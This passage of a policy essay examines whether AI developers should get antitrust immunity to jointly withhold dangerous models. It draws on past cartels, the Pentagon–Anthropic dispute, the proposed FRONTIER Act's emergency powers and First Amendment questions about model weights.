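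Sovinsky and Helland found that the probability of joining a venture fell by 30 per cent on average. Sovinsky, who published the final version alone, combined data on ventures formed between 1986 and 2001 with companies' financial data. In a version under her name alone, she found drops of 41 per cent among computer and semiconductor makers, 34 per cent among telecommunications companies and 33 per cent among oil refiners.

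These effects are large, but they do not mean that a third of the ventures were cartels. Some companies may have avoided lawful ventures because they feared a partner would accuse them of wrongdoing. The research statute was also extended to joint production in the same year, which complicates the comparison, although that change should have encouraged companies to join. Neither study covers a safety agreement with full immunity.

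Between 1933 and 1935, companies had a much broader antitrust exemption under the industry codes of the National Industrial Recovery Act. The codes were meant to help the economy recover and raise pay, but many also set minimum prices or limited production. The economists Mark Chicu, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth found that before the cement industry's code, a plant's prices tended to follow its nearest rival's costs, as one would expect if the two were competing. Under the code, this connection disappeared. Other industries had more trouble cooperating, and Barbara Alexander argued that codes often failed where companies had very different costs.

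The codes show that companies can use an exemption meant to serve the public as a way to stop competing. They are weaker evidence about a narrow exemption for agreements to hold back dangerous AI models, because many of the codes openly allowed companies to coordinate prices or output.

### Keeping business information apart

An agreement can prevent much of the spillover by using an independent laboratory and limiting notices to the fact that a hold has begun or ended, as in the outline for a Section 708 agreement. The evaluators Amodei wants to place inside every frontier company could do similar work. But they would see product plans and costs, so they should not work for two competing developers at once or carry information between them. They must also be independent of the industry. Under the smog agreement, a subcommittee of the carmakers' own trade association directed the exchange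 of technical data, so using a go-between did not protect the public.

The European Commission gave useful advice on this when it closed the AdBlue case. In a letter to the carmakers, *Case AT.40178* (2021), its competition department listed eight kinds of cooperation that it saw no reason to investigate further. For example, the carmakers could discuss a network for supplying AdBlue, as long as they anonymized and aggregated the data they shared to forecast demand. They could develop dosing software together because each company adapted it separately to its own cars. They could also agree on minimum quality requirements for parts because each remained free to demand more.

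AI developers could apply the same principles by building shared testing software that each runs on its own models, setting minimum requirements for safeguards, and publishing the total number of dangerous requests their filters blocked. However, the letter shows which precautions officials accept, not whether those precautions prevent collusion. Totals from only four companies would also do little to hide each company's figures, as with combined forecasts under the EU code.

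Officials could attend the developers' meetings, as they must under Section 708. This should discourage open discussion of prices, and records of the meetings could help investigators later. But an official cannot hear what executives tell each other outside the meetings. On Italy's match committee, the industry's representatives could outvote the official. An official needs the technical knowledge to recognise a disguised discussion of product plans, and the authority to end it.

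A narrow agreement gives the developers fewer reasons to meet and less to discuss. The finding about networks of competitors indirectly supports keeping the agreement narrow, since companies with many overlapping ventures were the ones that tended to collude. The developers should therefore avoid creating a separate forum for every hazard.

The final version of the court order in the smog settlement, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), let the carmakers do joint research but prohibited them from agreeing to delay pollution controls. An AI exemption could similarly let developers agree to delay dangerous models but not safeguards.

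### Weak limits and protected incumbents

The developers might choose a limit that looks strict but doesn't affect any model they plan to release. Suppose they agree to withhold any model that scores above 60 on a test of dangerous capabilities, knowing that none of their planned models will score above 45. The public might think the industry had dealt with the danger, and lawmakers might see less need to act. If a model that scored 40 could already give substantial help with a weapon, the agreement would make people less safe by reassuring them.

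Independent experts should therefore choose the limit, publish their reasons and reconsider it as the evidence changes. They could explain what kind of help a score of 60 represents without publishing the test questions. This would make a meaningless limit easier to criticise. But the experts may depend on the developers for money and for access to models, and nobody has yet shown that experts can set reliable limits for models more capable than today's.

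The opposite danger is that companies exaggerate a risk for commercial reasons. Madhavi Singh raises this concern about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos model from the public and gave more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, exclusive access so that they could find and fix security flaws. Singh accepts that advanced models create security risks, but she points out that OpenAI once held back GPT-2 as potentially too dangerous, and the large-scale harms it had warned of did not follow the model's release.

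Singh also worries that members gain a head start. Google can use Mythos to secure its browser while smaller rivals wait. The four developers' agreement has a similar weakness, because it stops a developer from selling a dangerous model but not from using it in-house. The developer could use the model to write commercial software or build its next model, and might then be in no hurry to end the hold. The agreement should limit in-house use to studying the model, fixing its safeguards, and doing approved defensive work.

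*Strategic Choice of Partners*, by Röller, Siebert and Tombak, offers some evidence that exclusion is a real danger. In its model, companies form research ventures partly to shut out rivals and gain market power, and data on ventures under the 1984 statute supported the model. Letting any frontier developer join on equal terms would reduce this risk, as long as the members do not set technical requirements that only they can afford to meet.

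Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express. He was speaking for himself and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" write the rules. Amodei's proposal partly answers these objections, because he asked only for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" and wants regulation to bind every US frontier company, including Anthropic. But rules that apply equally can still favour large companies, which can spread the cost of testing over many more customers. The joint limits Amodei also wants would require more than conversations.

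### Secrecy and lost lawsuits

A secret agreement can last a long time. The states in the smog case said they knew nothing of the alleged conspiracy until the Justice Department sued in 1969, about 16 years after it began. The Schiff and Banks bill would keep notices of joint delays confidential, so customers might not know about a delay either, and other experts could not point out if its limit was too weak.

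Immunity also gives participants less reason to report a sham agreement. Daimler avoided a large fine by exposing the AdBlue cartel. A developer in an exempt agreement faces no fine for the agreement itself, so it gains nothing by revealing that the safety limit is a sham. Developers that also fixed prices would still have the usual reasons to confess. Congress could restore the incentive to report sham limits by withdrawing immunity from developers that knowingly use one and protecting the first developer that reports it.

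Immunity would also block private lawsuits, which can act as a check when officials are unwilling to sue. In Europe, people harmed by the AdBlue cartel can sue and use the Commission's decision as binding proof that the conduct was illegal. An exemption would leave customers of the four developers without such a claim, even if the delay did nothing for safety. But the threat of these lawsuits is the main reason developers want immunity. Congress could protect developers from damages for what they did under the published terms, while letting customers ask a court to stop a delay that no longer serves its purpose.

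Publishing an agreement's terms also helps outsiders to challenge it, and the smog case provides some evidence for this. In August 1981 the Justice Department and the carmakers agreed to let restrictions in the 1969 settlement lapse. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected. In *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.* (1981), the judge cancelled the change because the department had not followed a law that required it to explain the change and invite public comments. The department and the carmakers later obtained a modified order, which still banned agreements to delay pollution controls. One case cannot show that publicity usually works, but here an outside group stopped a change that the government and the industry both wanted.

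Expiry dates are less useful if the companies can renew their own agreement. According to the states' complaint, the carmakers periodically amended and renewed their 1955 agreement, and the alleged delays continued. An AI exemption should expire unless officials publish new evidence that the danger remains and that the agreement still reduces it. They should also check that no company outside the agreement now sells an equally capable model.

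### Government leverage over the developers

Officials who can revoke a company's immunity can use that power to demand unrelated concessions. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 shows how this might happen. Anthropic's contract prohibited the military from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but in January Hegseth ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Amodei and threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act if it did not agree by that Friday.

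It was unclear whether the Act allowed this. Rozenshtein thought the government had a reasonable argument for demanding the existing model without the contractual restrictions, and a weaker one for making Anthropic retrain it. But he pointed out that Hegseth did not have to win in court, because a credible threat might be enough to change the company's behaviour. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, which left Anthropic isolated.

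Immunity would make it easier for officials to threaten developers. Under Section 708, they can end an agreement and its antitrust protection at any time. An official could hint that the four developers' agreement would survive only if one of them dropped its limits on military use. That developer would have to drop the limits, release a dangerous model, hold the model back alone, or risk treble damages by continuing the joint delay. If the official never put the demand in writing, the developer would have little evidence to show a judge.

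The Schiff and Banks bill gives the government less leverage, because the Attorney General would have to persuade a court to stop an agreement. Congress could also weaken the threat under Section 708 by requiring officials to publish their reasons for ending an agreement and by letting the protection continue for 90 days, so that developers have time to seek court review. The President could choose a sponsor that buys little AI, which would rule out the Pentagon.

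Nobody has tested these protections in a dispute over AI. Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes block a government order within days. But a developer would have to sue a government that is also its customer and regulator, and some developers would probably give in instead.

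## Would direct regulation of release work better?

A law requiring developers to withhold dangerous models would avoid most of the antitrust problem and bind companies that refuse to sign an agreement. Courts and the public could also check it more easily. But as of early December 2026, no American law written for frontier AI lets officials forbid a release, and the leading bill in Congress would let them do so only in an emergency. Neither a law nor an agreement could limit access to a dangerous capability for long if a foreign developer published the weights of an equally capable model.

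### Why obeying a rule is not a conspiracy

If Congress prohibited anyone from releasing a model that scores above 60 on an official biological-weapons test, the four developers would withhold the same models as under their own agreement, but without promising each other anything. Felstead writes that complying with a binding legal mandate is "plainly not a conspiracy among competitors". This matches the Supreme Court's reasoning in the Berkeley rent-control case.

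As under EU law, this protection would not cover a limit that the four developers agreed on among themselves to fill a gap in the rule.

Regulation can also displace antitrust law without saying so, which lawyers call implied immunity. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused ten investment banks of conspiring when they sold shares in new technology companies. The banks had allegedly made buyers promise to purchase more shares later at rising prices, or to pay unusually high commissions. The Supreme Court dismissed the antitrust claims by seven votes to one, because they clearly conflicted with securities law. It considered four things:

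1. whether the securities regulator had the power to supervise the conduct;
2. whether it had used that power;
3. whether applying both sets of laws could produce conflicting requirements;
4. whether the conduct was central to what securities law regulates.

Banks may lawfully cooperate to sell new shares, and the Court thought juries would often confuse this with a conspiracy. Banks that feared treble damages would avoid useful cooperation. The Court also saw less need for antitrust suits because investors could sue under securities law.

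The four developers couldn't claim implied immunity today, because no regulator supervises agreements to withhold AI models. If Congress created a regulator that oversaw joint testing, a court might dismiss an antitrust case about the testing. The court would probably not protect a private promise to withhold models, since the developers could obey both the regulator and antitrust law by deciding separately whether to withhold them. Congress can also rule out implied immunity, as it did for telephone companies in 1996 by stating that its new telecommunications law left antitrust law in force.

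### Can anyone forbid a release today?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the National Security Agency runs classified tests and the government has a period to examine models before release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Participation is voluntary. The government asks companies for their models 30 days before release, whereas an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The order also disclaims any authority to create a licensing requirement, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

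Officials nevertheless influenced releases that same month. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* that the administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. It calls this a "de facto" licensing scheme. Third Way, which argues for mandatory vetting in *Check Before Launch*, complains that officials treated Anthropic's model and a similar OpenAI model very differently, and that they lifted export restrictions on Anthropic's model without explaining why.

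State laws mainly require disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers removed the ban from the final law. Illinois's SB 315 also requires third-party audits, which the New York and California frontier laws do not, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). An auditor can criticise a developer's safety practices, but neither RAISE nor SB 315 appears to let state officials block a release.

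### The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House bill, would give federal officials that power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Before or at release, a developer would have to publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments.

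The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". One type of catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries by helping someone make a biological weapon. The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". Officials could therefore argue that a model that gives such help already presents an imminent risk, even if nobody is planning an attack. A developer would reply that "imminent" must mean more than that. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants officials to have more tools for making companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

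The Secretary could issue a provisional order before making a full finding. If one of the four developers received one on 1 March 2027, the developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days after the request to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order would expire by 15 April unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order, which would last 90 days. A final order issued on 15 April would run until 14 July. The Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on the latest facts.

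Officials might learn about a dangerous model too late to stop its release. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed private verifier. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. A smaller developer would not need a verifier and could publish its report and its model's weights on the same day, and a later order could not recover the weights.

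Trahan outlined a revised bill on 19 November but had not released its text by the end of the month. The original would override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, while the new version would let states keep stronger ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

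Other bills would regulate different stages. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers systems already offered to others, so it would not prevent a first release. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further than the four developers' agreement. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

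### How long would the capability stay scarce?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the leading models. If the four developers withhold a model that one of them would have released on 1 March 2027, and open-weight developers outside the agreement stay about four months behind, people will be able to download an equally capable model by about 1 July. If the four withhold their model for a year, their customers will go without it for the last eight months even though releasing it would no longer give attackers anything new.

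An American competitor might catch up sooner. The following table adds an invented fifth American developer that is two months behind and an invented second group of foreign open-weight developers that is nine months behind.

| Who has to hold back | Who releases the capability first | How long it stays scarce |
|---|---|---|
| The four developers | The fifth American developer | 2 months |
| Every American developer | The leading foreign open-weight developers | 4 months |
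| Every American developer and the leading foreign ones | The second foreign group | 9 months |

In this example, an American law doubles the delay, but an agreement that included the leading foreign developers would add more. The four-month estimate is only a rough guide to any particular danger because it measures general capability, and open-weight developers might be further behind in biology. Withholding a model could also lengthen the gap, because some open-weight developers train their models on the leaders' answers. If somebody stole and published a withheld model's weights, the capability would immediately become widely available.

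Even four months could be useful, because governments could tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA and approved researchers could use the model to prepare vaccines and tests. But the benefit would be smaller than the full-year calculation suggests. In the earlier European example, the agreement saved an average of 1,000 lives a year. If it worked for only four months of the year, it would save about 333.

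The FRONTIER Act might also stop covering some dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. Officials could raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but could not lower it. If a developer used half that much computing to match the capability of a model trained at the threshold, the law would not cover the new model. The four developers' agreement would still cover any signatory's model that failed the test.

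### Advantages of a law

A law would bind even the developer that would gain most from refusing to cooperate. If four of five developers agreed to hold back their dangerous models, the fifth could sell to all the customers waiting for those models. A law would place the same restriction on all five, so the four would have less reason to fear losing business.

Public officials can also enforce a law before the harm occurs. Under the FRONTIER Act, if a developer was about to violate an emergency order, the Attorney General could get an injunction to stop it. The developer could owe up to $10 million per day of violation, and anyone who deliberately broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. The $500 million penalty in the four developers' sample notice is larger than the maximum civil fine for a violation lasting up to 49 days. However, a contract cannot impose prison sentences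 on executives, and the other three developers would have to discover the breach and enforce the penalty themselves.

Regulation also removes much of the need for rivals to watch each other. The verifier would report to the government, so competitors would not have to learn when a model had failed or what safeguards cost to run. This would reduce the risk of price-fixing without relying on developers to keep that information from their sales teams.

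The public would also learn more under the FRONTIER Act than under the Schiff and Banks bill, which would have the Justice Department keep notices secret. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with dangerous details redacted, and send Congress every order within three days. A developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which would have to hear the case quickly. The act is weaker on provisional orders, which a developer generally could not challenge in court until the Secretary issued a final order.

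### Advantages of an agreement

Developers can revise an agreement faster than officials can revise a regulation. If a new way of using a model made the biological-weapons test too easy to pass, the four developers could replace the test within days. Under Section 708 they would need official approval for the change, but they could begin with a plan that already allowed such updates. A regulator would usually have to publish a proposal, consider comments and explain its decision. The FRONTIER Act reduces this delay by letting verifiers improve their own methods, and a provisional order could take effect as soon as the Secretary served it.

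Getting the law passed may take longer still. Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft on 4 June, and by September the FRONTIER Act had still not had a hearing. Obernolte called the work on his AI bills "a frustratingly slow process" (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). State bills can stall too. A Utah bill requiring safety plans passed a House committee without opposition but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

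This is a good argument for a Section 708 agreement, which needs no new law. It is a weak argument for the Schiff and Banks exemption, because Congress would have to pass that too. If Congress is going to pass a law anyway, it could require the delay instead of permitting it.

Developers also know their models better than officials do. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) illustrates the difficulty in its review of a proposal for mandatory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the agency missed its deadline. If developers released 24 frontier models a year and each test took three weeks, a single CAISI team could test 17 of them, and the other seven would reach the market without a finished test.

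Hiring outside experts would help. Trahan's office argues in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that a market for them would take years to develop. The four developers could start sooner with their own researchers, but those researchers work for companies that want to sell the models.

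An agreement could also apply across borders without a treaty. A French developer could promise to withhold its model everywhere, whereas an American regulator would struggle to control what the developer sold in France. But the developer would still need protection from competition law in each important market, which removes much of the advantage.

Industry could still influence direct regulation. Large developers could lobby for expensive tests that smaller rivals cannot afford, and a verifier might be lenient to keep a paying customer. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses both problems by exempting smaller companies from the verifier requirement and letting officials revoke a verifier's licence. Developers have even more room to serve their own interests in a private agreement, because they choose the limit themselves.

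### Free speech and model weights

A developer that wanted to publish its weights could argue that a ban violates its First Amendment right to free speech. American courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects the source code of encryption software because programmers use code to exchange ideas. But the following year another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

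Weights are probably easier to regulate than source code, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation or an argument, although researchers do study them. If a court followed the DVD case, the government would have to show that its ban served a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. A ban on publishing weights that give real help with a biological weapon would have a good chance of surviving, but a court would be much more likely to strike down a ban on publishing the weights of every powerful model.

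The developer would also object that officials were restricting its speech before publication. Courts are especially suspicious of such restrictions and usually want a judge to review them promptly. The delay before a court can review a provisional order would therefore be a weakness of the FRONTIER Act, even though the bill lets developers bring constitutional challenges to the emergency power sooner.

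A voluntary agreement avoids much of this difficulty because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so the four developers may decide not to publish something. But the Constitution still bars officials from threatening companies until they agree. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, claimed that New York's financial regulator had pressured insurers and banks to stop doing business with it. The regulator had allegedly offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer helped. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue, saying that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others, but may not coerce companies in order to punish or suppress the group's speech.

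An official could therefore invite the four developers to write a Section 708 agreement and explain why it is needed. If the official threatened to cancel a developer's unrelated government contracts unless it signed, the agreement would no longer be voluntary. The developer would still have to show that the official was trying to suppress speech, which would be harder in a dispute about dangerous weights than in one about a group's political views. If officials threatened cloud companies to stop them hosting the fifth developer's weights, that developer might have a better claim, because it never agreed to hold back and the officials would be acting through intermediaries, as in the gun-rights case.

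Congress has shown some interest in this kind of informal pressure, known as jawboning. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft that would have required a study of jawboning and censorship of AI companies, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

### Making a private agreement binding on everyone

Congress could combine the developers' knowledge with public enforcement, much as it has for electricity. In 2003, when reliability standards for American power companies were voluntary, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Two years later Congress created a system in which an industry-backed organisation writes the standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them or sends them back. Approved standards bind all power companies, including those that opposed them.

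An AI version could work like this:

1. The four developers propose a biological-weapons test, a score that triggers a hold and the safeguards that end it.
2. The Commerce Department publishes the parts that are safe to disclose and invites comments from rivals, customers and independent scientists.
3. The department approves the proposal, sends it back or writes its own standard if the companies' version is too weak.
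4. The approved standard binds every frontier developer in the American market, and officials decide when a particular model must stay off it.

As with a state law, the developers could safely propose such a standard together, but they would need separate protection if they jointly withheld models while the department was still considering it. A Section 708 agreement could cover this period and end on the day the binding standard took effect.

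The FRONTIER Act as introduced could interfere with that temporary agreement. Under the Act, federal officials may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. If an official confirmed a hold under a Section 708 agreement, the developer could claim that the decision was unenforceable. The official might answer that the agreement addressed a risk that was not yet imminent, but the President's finding would probably have stressed how urgent the danger was. Congress could avoid the conflict by expressly allowing Section 708 agreements to continue alongside emergency orders.
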